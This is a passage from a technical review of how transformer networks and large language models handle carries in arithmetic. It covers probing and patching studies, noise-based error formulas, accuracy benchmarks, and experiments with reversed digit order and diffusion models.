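The successful networks represent the incoming carry as an angle. Their internal states at the space before a digit form a ring, and the position around the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. To test whether the networks use this angle, the researchers copied the state at that space from one problem into another with the same or nearly the same raw sum but a different carry. In column 3, replacing a carry of 10 with a carry of 5 after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer digit to match the new carry in 84% of cases.

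In a wider test with carry changes of several sizes, the copied state shifted the digit by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases for column 3, with similar results for columns 1, 2 and 7. In columns 4 to 6, it had only part of the expected effect. The carry into column 4 seems to form first at the space before the next digit to the left, which also depends on that carry, and to reach column 4's own space late. Because the paired problems had matching raw sums, the test can't show whether the copied state holds the carry or the column's total.

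The remaining wrong digits are mostly in columns 3 and 4 and are almost always off by one. They could come from a carry that is one too large or too small, or from a small error on the circle that the network uses to represent digits. Either way, unlike the network trained without spaces, these networks have a method for the middle columns but make small mistakes in carrying it out.

### Carries without overlapping products

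Multiplying by a single digit separates the effect of carries from that of overlapping digit products, because each column contains only one product. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network to multiply five-digit numbers by one digit. It learned the units digit and the leading digit faster than the four digits between them, because the units digit has no incoming carry and the leading digit consists only of a carry.

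The network first learned digit products that create no carry, then products that create one, then how to add an incoming carry. Columns that both receive and produce a carry came last. These were hardest when several occurred in a row, as in 47134 × 9 = 424206. In the tens column, 3 × 9 = 27 would carry a 2, but the incoming 3 raises the total to 30, so the column carries a 3. Adding that 3 to the 9 in the hundreds column gives 12, which creates another carry.

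The outgoing carry depends on the incoming one more often in multiplication by a single digit than in addition, where it does so in 10% of columns. In multiplication, it can do so in 80% of columns when the multiplier is 9, and in 28% on average across all ten multipliers. When the network wrote answers from left to right, its attention heads covered only three neighbouring digits, too few to track a long chain of carries.

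*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that wrote the units digit first. It used one attention head mainly for digit products, another for carries and a third for columns that receive a carry and pass one on. Disabling any of these heads sharply raised the loss on its own subtask but had much less effect on the other heads' subtasks.

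Even so, carries alone do not make accuracy collapse in the middle digits. Zhao and colleagues found that networks multiplying a 40-digit number by one digit learned the product's digits from both ends at once, whatever order they wrote them in. Learning moved up from the units digit and down from the highest digit to the third, so the two directions met near the units end rather than in the middle.

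### What overlapping products add

Qiu and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects most clearly by varying which digits of a five-digit multiplier could be nonzero. The table gives the percentage of correct digits in each column when the network wrote from the left. A "d" marks a random digit.

| Column | Multiplier 0000d | Multiplier d000d | Multiplier 000dd | Multiplier ddddd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
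| 0 (units) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 20.0 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 98.4 | 40.2 | 45.2 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 95.2 | 100 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 100 | 96.9 | 100 | 39.9 |
| 9 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 91.3 |

With the multiplier 0000d, carries run through every column and accuracy never falls below 94%. With d000d, only column 4 adds two products of digits, and its accuracy drops to 28.6%. Column 5 contains one product but receives a carry from column 4, and its accuracy drops to 40.2%. Columns 0 to 3 are as accurate as before. Writing the units first raised accuracy in columns 4 and 5 only to 34.4% and 42.5%, so writing order is not the main cause either.

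The 28.6% accuracy is close to the 27% expected from a network that has the right carry but uses only one of the two products. Column 1 of 000dd, which also has two products and a simple carry, is similar at 32.0%. Columns 2 to 4 of 000dd also have two products, but their carries come from columns that the network already gets wrong, and accuracy falls to about 20%. If the network does use only one product, the second product accounts for most of the loss and the unreliable carry for a smaller part. Qiu and colleagues didn't check whether the network ignores one product.

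Carries in a full product are also hard partly because they depend on many digit products. For column 4 of a four-digit product, columns 2 and 3 alone give the correct incoming carry about 96% of the time, so the network can usually ignore the lower columns. But those two columns contain seven digit products, and the network has to add nearly all of them accurately.

The number of digit products in a column doesn't fully explain how hard the column is to learn. With the additional training signal, Bai and colleagues' network learned column 5 last, although that column has two products and column 3 has four. The carry into column 5 depends on 13 products in the columns to its right, compared with six for column 3. The networks trained with spaces learned columns 2 and 5 at about the same time, although column 2 has three products and column 5 has two.

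Writing out the digit products doesn't remove the difficulty of adding them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote each digit product correctly, with the right number of zeros, then had to add as many as nine of these terms in a single step. It got none of the multi-digit answers right. The study attributes this to having too few layers, which seems too strong because the networks trained with spaces also had six layers and added as many as 16 digit products internally.

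*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication depends on distant digits only because numbers are written in a line. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid already handles part of the task by putting the right digits together. The result therefore supports the view that the middle columns are hard for an ordinary transformer because it has to find and combine the right pairs.

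Depth does help when training also includes easy problems. When Qiu and colleagues added problems whose multiplier had only one nonzero digit, accuracy on full five-digit products written from the left rose from 0% with one or two layers to 79.1% with twelve. An eight-layer model reached 64.9% with the easy problems but only 1.6% without them, which is consistent with the failure of Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network.

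### Wrong digits with the right parity

If carries caused most multiplication errors, the wrong digits would usually be off by one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested this with five small open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit products to three-digit by four-digit ones. They first tried the noise model that Wen and colleagues had fitted to addition, in which errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. For two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, it fitted worse than a flat line, with an R² of −1.74 (a perfect fit scores 1 and a flat line 0).

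Accuracy fell as more columns produced carries, for every problem size with enough carry-free examples to compare. This is only weak evidence that carries cause the errors, because a multiplication such as 40 × 22 = 880 avoids carries only because its factors have small digits and zeros, which also make the digit products easier.

Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd). Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity. A carry that is off by one always flips the digit's parity, so such carries can explain at most 7.3% of these errors.

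Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than which digit it is. That would fit earlier findings that language models represent numbers with repeating patterns of several periods, one of which could distinguish even from odd. They have not yet looked inside the model to check. The figure was 69.5% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance. Both got fewer than 30% of all the problems right, so other errors could be obscuring a similar pattern.

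The pattern reverses in Qwen3.5-2B's highest columns. Off-by-one errors make up 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, compared with about 20% for random wrong digits. Bolton and colleagues attribute them to accumulated carry errors. But a model that estimates a product's size from the leading operand digits would also tend to miss by one in these columns. For example, estimating 93 × 47 = 4371 as 90 × 40 = 3600 makes the leading digit one too low. Qwen3.5-2B's answers had an average relative error of only 1.1%, so it clearly estimates a product's size well, and the off-by-one errors could come from that estimate instead of a carry.

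## Models that treat carry errors as noise

A noise model treats errors as random rather than as the result of a missing step. If a network's method is sound but imprecise, a formula with one or two adjustable parameters should describe how often it fails. Researchers published three such formulas in 2026. One gives every close carry the same probability of error, another adds random error to the carry potential, and a third has error accumulate with the length of the task.

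### How frontier models get long sums wrong

The simplest formula comes from a study of long sums in large commercial models. Bie and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told each model to write just the answer. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and, if a reply contained several numbers, marking the one closest to the correct sum.

In these February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already made errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, though it sometimes failed to use the code or miscopied the result.

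To find misalignments, Bie and colleagues added each pair again with one number shifted by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. At least six digits have to match, which would happen by chance only about 0.002% of the time. A stricter test would miss real cases, because models that misalign the numbers tend to make further mistakes.

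Random errors would also rarely meet their test for close-carry errors. The column total must be 9 or 10, each of which occurs in about 9.5% of columns, and the wrong digit must be off by one in the matching direction. Only about 2% of random wrong digits would meet both conditions.

Misalignments and close-carry errors together made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 77.5% of GPT-4o's, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 erred mostly by misaligning the numbers. Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

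Tokenization seems to affect misalignment. The three-digit cycle in GPT-5's accuracy also appears in the misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. The models with single-digit tokens showed no such cycle but misaligned numbers more often overall. Longer tokens may therefore help a model align numbers, except when a short token is left over at the end.

### One chance of error per close carry

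A close-carry error usually leaves most of the answer intact, which suggested to Bie and colleagues that each one might happen independently of the others. In their formula, a model fails at every close carry with the same probability p. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, a model gets 46% of sums with 15 close carries right. The formula also predicts that the first error comes after i correct close carries with probability p(1 − p)^i, which declines from 5% at the first close carry to 2.4% at the fifteenth.

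Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They excluded sums in which a model made some other kind of error, and they chose p for each model to match its overall error rate. The formula therefore matches the number of errors automatically, and the test is how well it predicts their distribution over the 15 positions. Its predictions were close for Gemma 3 27B and less close for the other models. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which is on average about five columns from the units end. This fits their higher accuracy on low-order digits in general.

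A model's errors can match the curve well even if some close carries are riskier than others. If there were two equally common types of close carry, and a model failed at 10% of one type and never at the other, its first errors in random sums would follow the same curve as if p were 5% everywhere. A rule that always failed on one kind of column would also pass the test.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent within a carry chain, because later digits can be inferred from correct earlier ones. For example, the risks of error at the three close carries in 35556 + 24447 = 60003 are linked. This dependence is hard to detect in random sums, because only about one in ten close carries comes just after a propagating column.

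### Scores from October 2026

Newer models make far fewer errors. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length, including sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. In the results dated 31 October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

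Five models with downloadable weights got between 149 and 199 right. They failed mostly because they reached the limit of 32,768 output tokens, so we can learn little from these failures about how well the models carry. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and well under the limit, so a reader couldn't tell from their form that they were wrong.

The 40 longest sums contain about 26,000 columns, of which about 4,900 should be close carries. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type, but if all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were close-carry errors, it failed at roughly one close carry in 1,600. At that rate, it would get 99% of Bie and colleagues' 75-digit sums right. But the allowance left room for written working, so the rate applies to a whole calculation, not to a carry worked out in a single step.

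### Noise in the carry potential

Wen and colleagues model the noise as an error in the network's estimate of the carry potential, Φ, before the network rounds it down to get the carry. The error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and they fit σ to the data.

Let δ be the part of Φ after the decimal point. The carry comes out one too small if the error is below −δ, and one too large if the error is at least 1 − δ. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the chance of a wrong carry is

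P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

The table gives this probability for three values of σ.

| Distance of Φ from the nearest whole number | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 34.5% | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 33.8% | 42.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 20.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | effectively 0 | 0.003% | 4.6% |

Wen and colleagues call the shape a bathtub, because the error rate is high near each whole number and low in between. One of their examples is 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060. Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, wrote the first six digits, 131528, correctly but then wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The potential at that digit is 0.899, so the noise would have to exceed 0.101 to produce the spurious carry. With σ = 0.05, that happens about 2% of the time.

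They fitted the curve to Qwen3-4B's errors on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, stopping each answer at its first wrong digit. The best fit had σ of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. The fit covers only digits that were off by one, which made up 93% of errors in a separate breakdown. Fits for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit sums and Gemma-3-4B-IT on ten-digit sums had R² values of about 0.7, with σ of about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively.

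At σ = 0.05, about 98% of wrong carries should occur where Φ is within 0.1 of a whole number. In two-number sums this is the close-carry range, where Bie and colleagues also place the errors. They give every close carry the same risk, while the risk on the noise curve rises from about 2% at the edges of the range to 50% at the threshold.

The formula predicts the number of errors less well. In random sums, every value of δ is about equally likely, so the average error rate per digit is close to 0.8σ. Multiplying the per-digit accuracies gives a rough prediction of whole-answer accuracy, which can be compared with what Wen and colleagues measured on sums of three numbers.

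| Model | Digits per number | σ | Whole answers right, predicted | Whole answers right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | 67% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 10 | 0.07 | 56% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | 61% | 56.3% |

The prediction is close for Qwen3-8B but far too high for the smaller models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have about the same σ, yet Qwen3-8B gets twice as many answers right on longer numbers. Errors that aren't off by one are too rare to explain the gap, so the smaller models seem to make many off-by-one errors that the fitted noise doesn't account for.

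### More operands and the end columns

The bathtub shape persists when Wen and colleagues give Qwen3-4B more numbers to add, but σ rises from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. With five numbers, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers has a 4.6% chance of producing a wrong carry.

They suggest that more operands dilute the model's attention, which makes its estimate noisier. If each operand added the same amount of independent noise, σ would grow with the square root of the number of operands, or by about 29% from three to five, but the fitted σ grows fivefold. It may therefore also reflect other difficulties, such as how rarely sums of five numbers appeared in training.

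The end columns again differ from the interior ones. Near the units end, the potential can take only a few values, so errors cannot rise and fall smoothly across its range. Wen and colleagues attribute the leading column's different profile to less uncertainty about its carry.

One of Quirke and colleagues' small addition networks also has a bathtub curve when incompletely trained. In the fully trained version, the internal states for different digits form more isolated clusters. A bathtub curve can therefore be a temporary stage in learning a more exact method. For multiplication, however, Bolton and colleagues found that the curve fitted worse than a flat line.

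Because Wen and colleagues fit σ separately for each model and task, the curve doesn't predict how accurate a new model will be. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a stricter test of similar formulas for counting items in long texts. The test uses a normal-noise formula for models that answer directly and an independent-step formula for models that reason first. On counts left out of the fitting, R² fell only from 0.858 to 0.828 for direct answers and from 0.942 to 0.924 for reasoning. A comparable test for carries would fit σ on some potentials or lengths and predict the errors on others.

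### Reading and steering the carry

If noise pushes a nearly correct potential over a threshold, the model's activations should contain traces of the right carry even when it outputs the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues looked for these traces in Qwen3-4B's final layer.

They first tried changing the activations, using addition problems in which the column's raw sum ends in 3, so a carry of 1 makes the digit 4 and a carry of 2 makes it 5. They averaged the activations for each case and shifted individual activations along the line between the two averages.

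| Φ | Correct digit | Digit written | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 towards 5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 towards 4 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 towards 5 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 towards 4 |

The two wrong digits needed smaller pushes than the two right ones, so the transformer was closer to a tie when it made the errors. The noise model predicts this, but it is weak evidence that the transformer represents a carry potential. The line runs from activations that produce a 4 to activations that produce a 5, and the final layer feeds directly into the choice of digit. A push along this line could change the answer by favouring one digit over the other, without changing any carry.

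They also trained probes on the same layer, at the fifth digit of the answer. The probes identified the model's own output digit with 98.8% accuracy, the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6%, the incoming carry with 96.8% and the correct answer digit with 94.9%. Rounding down a probe's estimate of Φ gave the right carry 92.1% of the time. A probe that predicted whether the model's digit was right was only 82.4% accurate, so there is no clear internal signal of an error.

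The probe's high accuracy for the carry is weak evidence that the model keeps a separate record of it, because a probe could infer the carry from the raw sum and the output digit whenever that digit is correct. For example, if the raw sum ends in 7 and the model correctly writes an 8, the carry must be 1. The probe's accuracy is more useful as evidence in cases where the model writes the wrong digit.

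In Qwen3-4B, the raw sum and the carry potential both become readable to the probes at layer 24 of 36. Applying the model's own output step to earlier layers does not reveal the answer digit until about layer 30. This gap gives some support to the view that the probes read part of the calculation and not just its result.

### Repairing wrong digits

Wen and colleagues then used the probes to correct the model's answers. One probe estimates the raw sum and another estimates the carry potential, and together these estimates imply an answer digit. If the model's digit differs, the procedure replaces it with the implied one. A more cautious version accepts either neighbouring carry when the estimated potential is within 0.1 of a whole number.

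| Source of the replacement digit | Digits right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 86.3% | – | – |
| Probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Raw-sum and potential probes, cautious version | 89.6% | 30.5% | 98.1% |
| Raw-sum and carry probes | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Raw-sum probe and true carry | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True raw sum and carry probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

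The cautious version raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. So some information about the right answer was still present when the model wrote a wrong digit. But the probes recovered the right digit in fewer than half of these cases, even without the cautious rule.

When the true carry is supplied from outside the model, 96.0% of digits are correct. This shows that the raw sum is usually readable, but not that the model had the right carry.

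Wen and colleagues conclude that the carry is the main bottleneck, since supplying the true raw sum instead gives only 90.5%. Most of that difference comes from digits the model already got right, where errors in the carry probe do more damage. On digits the model got wrong, the raw-sum probe is right 69.3% of the time and the carry probe 65.4%. The raw sum is nearly as hard to recover as the carry on these digits, but the noise model assumes the raw sum is correct.

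The 65.4% is also not much above the 50% that guessing would give, because only two carries are plausible when the potential is close to a whole number.

The repairs are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If noise pushes the model's internal potential over a threshold, a probe that reads that potential should give the wrong carry, consistent with the wrong digit. But the cautious version changes a digit only when the estimated potential is clearly inconsistent with it, so the errors it repairs seem to have another source, perhaps the step where the model combines the carry with the raw sum to choose a digit.

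A probe may also compute a carry that the model never calculated. The repair probes were small networks with two hidden layers, trained on about 8,000 addition problems. If the activations contained the raw sums of nearby columns, such a probe could combine them to estimate the potential.

Besides patching, Dalton tried two other ways of controlling the carries that probes could read in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first, pushing activations in the directions the probes had found, did not change the carries as intended. The second learns which part of an activation to swap between two sums. On 64 test pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's later training and 12.5% in the final model. Wen and colleagues' steering test was easier to pass because the steering only had to change one digit.

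### Error that builds up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, leave carries aside and predict how often a model gets a whole answer right. They start from an imaginary transformer that solves the task perfectly and make four assumptions:

- The real model behaves like the perfect one with slightly wrong parameters.
- It writes a wrong token when the difference between its internal output and the perfect one exceeds a threshold.
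- The largest such difference in an answer has q independent components, each normally distributed.
- The standard deviation of those components grows in proportion to the length of the task, c.

The reason for the last assumption is that the model pays some attention to irrelevant tokens. A longer task has more of them, and if the same wrong parameters process them all, the small errors add up instead of cancelling. The resulting formula for accuracy is

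a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. In plainer terms, a is the probability that the average of q squared standard normal numbers is less than 1/(rc²). The parameter r measures the noise, and q is supposed to reflect the number of plausible wrong tokens.

When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.004, which is close to the fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on plain addition. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy if every digit had the same independent chance of error, with that chance set to match the formula's accuracy at 20 digits.

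| Digits | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Same independent risk for every digit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 68% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% |
| 40 | 14% | 22% |
| 80 | 4% | 5% |
| 160 | 1% | 0.2% |

In their formula, accuracy stays high for short numbers, then drops quickly and levels off into a long tail. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant risk per output token did not fit their data well. This doesn't contradict Bie and colleagues, who tested independence only on sums with 15 close carries. Errors could be independent within sums of one length while the risk per digit changes with length. To match the table, that risk would have to rise from about 0.9% at 10 digits to 4.7% at 40.

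Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering. The tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, choosing non-adjacent list items with the largest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, decimal addition with and without a prescribed algorithm, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 per model at each length. The formula fitted well in most cases.

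### Addition with an imposed algorithm

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths, which would violate the formula's assumption that a model uses one slightly imperfect procedure throughout.

They therefore wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and spells out every step. The model lists the digits of each number, reverses both lists, pairs the digits, adds each pair, works through the carries and reverses the result. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

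The table gives the fitted parameters for both kinds of addition and the accuracy they imply for 20-digit numbers.

| Model | Plain addition: r, q | Implied accuracy at 20 digits | Imposed algorithm: r, q | Implied accuracy at 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0041, 1.5 | 50% | 0.0017, 3.5 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0039, 2.3 | 45% | 0.0010, 3.1 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0011, 0.24 | 88% (poor fit) | 0.0022, 0.56 | 75% |

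The algorithm seems to have made Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 much more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more predictable but apparently no more accurate, although the poor fit for plain addition makes that comparison uncertain.

The restored fit is consistent with the idea that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been switching methods, but the prompt also makes the model separate the digits and write down intermediate results, either of which could smooth out its accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli inferred the switching from the irregular curve and did not identify the methods.

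The fitted values of q are also hard to interpret as numbers of plausible wrong tokens. A value of 0.56 can't be a count. On the repeated multiply-and-add task, q is 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both models choose from the same possible answers.

The fits also do not settle how the error builds up. If the errors from different tokens were independent, the standard deviation of the total error would grow with the square root of the length rather than with the length. On the multiply-and-add task, the square-root version fitted slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 and slightly worse for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli preferred linear growth because it gave smaller values of q, such as 13.9 instead of 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

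Because the formula averages over all inputs of a given length, it doesn't predict which sums or digits will go wrong. It also covers errors unrelated to carrying. In their conference slides, Raju and Netrapalli give the example of 9627541239 + 2928938366 = 12556479605, for which a model answered 12556479065. The model swapped the 6 and the 0 near the end, which a missed or spurious carry would not cause.

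If errors come from attention to irrelevant digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit had its own power of x. Its fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and it became more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also told the model to write out each column's total, work through the carries and check its copying, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

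## Reversing the digits and writing out the steps

Raju and Netrapalli made Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy predictable by prompting the model to reverse the digits and start with the units. In that order, each new digit depends on only one column and one carry, and the model can recover the carry from what it has already written.

*The Confidence Shortcut* explains how the two operand digits and the written answer digit of the column just completed determine its outgoing carry. The operand digits are enough unless they add up to 9. In that case, an answer digit of 9 means that no carry came in, so none goes out, while a 0 means that a carry came in and goes on to the next column.

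The table works through 35556 + 24447 = 60003 in both orders.

| Digit | Raw sum | Columns to read when starting from the left | What determines the carry when starting from the units | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | 0 | nothing to the right | 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | units add up to 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 2 | tens add up to 9, answer digit 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 3 | hundreds add up to 9, answer digit 0 | 1 | 0 |
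| Ten thousands | 5 | 4 | thousands add up to 9, answer digit 0 | 1 | 6 |

In 35556 + 24442 = 59998, the units add up to 8 with no carry, so the tens digit is 9. Each column to the left of the tens then has a 9 to its right instead of a 0, and no carry enters it.

### What reversal should change

If limited lookahead causes the errors on long carry chains, those errors should disappear when a model writes the units digit first. Errors in single steps should remain, because a model that sometimes adds 7 and 8 wrongly will do so in either digit order. Accuracy would still fall as numbers get longer, but not as carry chains get longer.

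A single error can still spread to later digits. If a model writes 9 instead of 0 for the tens digit of 35556 + 24447 and then carries correctly from there, it gets 59993 instead of 60003, which has four wrong digits. Longer chains can therefore produce more wrong digits without producing more wrong answers.

Reversal would also help a model with a noisy estimate of the carry potential. Starting from the left, the model has to distinguish potentials of 1.0003 and 0.9998, a difference of 0.0005, to tell our two sums apart. If it starts from the units, it only has to distinguish a total of 10 from a total of 9 in the neighbouring column, a difference of 0.1 in potential. So if reversal removes the chain-length effect, the effect could have come from either a short lookahead or a noisy potential.

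### One network, two orders

Researchers usually have to train a separate network for each digit order, so the networks may differ in other ways. *The Confidence Shortcut* avoids this problem with masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. It compares the usual practice of filling in whichever digit the model is most confident about with filling in the units first, using the same trained network and no outside help with digits or carries.

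The networks have two layers and 350,000 parameters, and were trained on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. Besides standard training, the study tested two methods that favour digits that are already easy for the network. PUMA trains on partial answers filled in in order of the network's confidence, and PAPL gives more weight to digits the network already predicts well. The table gives the percentage of sums each network got right, out of 500 for each minimum number of consecutive propagating columns.

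| Propagating columns in a row | Standard: most confident first | Standard: units first | PUMA: most confident first | PUMA: units first | PAPL: most confident first | PAPL: units first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 4 or more | 99.8 | 100 | 86.8 | 100 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| 12 or more | 99.6 | 100 | 86.4 | 100 | 61.8 | 72.4 |
| 20 or more | 98.4 | 100 | 82.6 | 100 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
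| 28 or more | 99.2 | 100 | 90.8 | 100 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

As predicted, writing the units first removes every error for standard training and PUMA. The same holds for LLaDA-8B, a pretrained diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. On 200 sums with 28 propagating columns, it failed on 8.5% when it started with the digits it was most confident about, and on none when it started with the units.

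PUMA's errors follow a simple rule. In about a third of cases, the network filled in the digit just left of the chain before any digit in the chain itself. It filled it in as if a carry came in when that digit's own column added up to 10 or more, and as if none did when the column added up to 8 or less. This is a guess, because a column's own sum doesn't affect whether a carry comes in. The digit was right in all 441 cases where the guess matched the true carry and wrong in all 310 where it didn't. The wrong guesses make up about 14% of the cases, which is roughly PUMA's whole failure rate on long chains. The network can carry correctly, but it makes these errors when it fills in the digit before working out the carry.

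PAPL is the exception, since its accuracy collapses on long chains in both digit orders. Independent errors in single steps don't explain the collapse. If each propagating column had the same chance of error, 94.2% accuracy with four of them would imply about 66% with 28, but the network got only 3%. A network may not learn to use the carry even when it is readily available.

### Training networks to start with the units

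Most language models write in a fixed order, so researchers reverse the digits of the answers in the training data. Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that this let a small network learn three-digit addition perfectly, and that the network needed fewer examples still if the data also included each column's digit and carry. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) padded all numbers to the same length with zeros, and reversing the answers then raised accuracy on five-digit products from 59% to 100%. Without the padding, accuracy with reversed answers was only 2%. Qiu and colleagues found that reversal did little for columns with two digit products.

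In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on reversed sums of up to 40 digits, with each digit labeled by place. The best network solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one, and over 90% of them were single wrong digits. Both findings fit local carrying. About half of all columns receive a carry, so similar error counts mean the error rate is roughly the same with or without one. A wrong digit should cause an error in the next column only if its own column is propagating, as about 10% of columns are.

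Reversal is a poor test for models that have already learned to write numbers the usual way. When Dalton asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to write its answers from right to left, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% in the final model and from 81.6% to 22.7% at the earliest of the three training stages. The two conditions used different sums, but that alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. The unfamiliar format probably hurts accuracy more than local carries help it.

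### Reversed answers learned from the top down

In *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026), Zhao and colleagues reported that their networks for adding four numbers learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, whether they wrote the answer's digits in ordinary or reversed order. The network that used the ordinary order learned faster overall.

The same order appeared with reversed operands and with two other arrangements of the answer digits, as well as in networks of up to 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with a billion parameters. It also appeared when the networks added only two numbers, so the number of operands can't fully explain why Quirke and Barez's network learned the units digit fastest. One variant, which let each position attend in both directions to everything written so far, learned the units before the tens.

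The network that failed to learn the lower digits without training on the thousands digit wrote its answers in reverse. It produced the lower digits before the thousands digit, so they can't have depended on reading it. They must have depended on something the network learned internally while training to predict the thousands digit, such as an estimate of the higher carries. Partway through training, the network's answers were also close to the true total even when many lower digits were wrong.

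This shows that a reversed format doesn't make a network learn the pen-and-paper method from the units upwards, but it doesn't show which method the finished network uses. The tests on unusual sums are more useful for that. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add two, three or four numbers from 0 to 999 with reversed answers, kept versions that got over 97% of ordinary sums right, and tested them on three special sets of sums.

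| Test | Example | Two numbers, % right | Three numbers, % right | Four numbers, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry from every column | 999 + 999 = 1998 | 99.99 | 99.48 | 95.17 |
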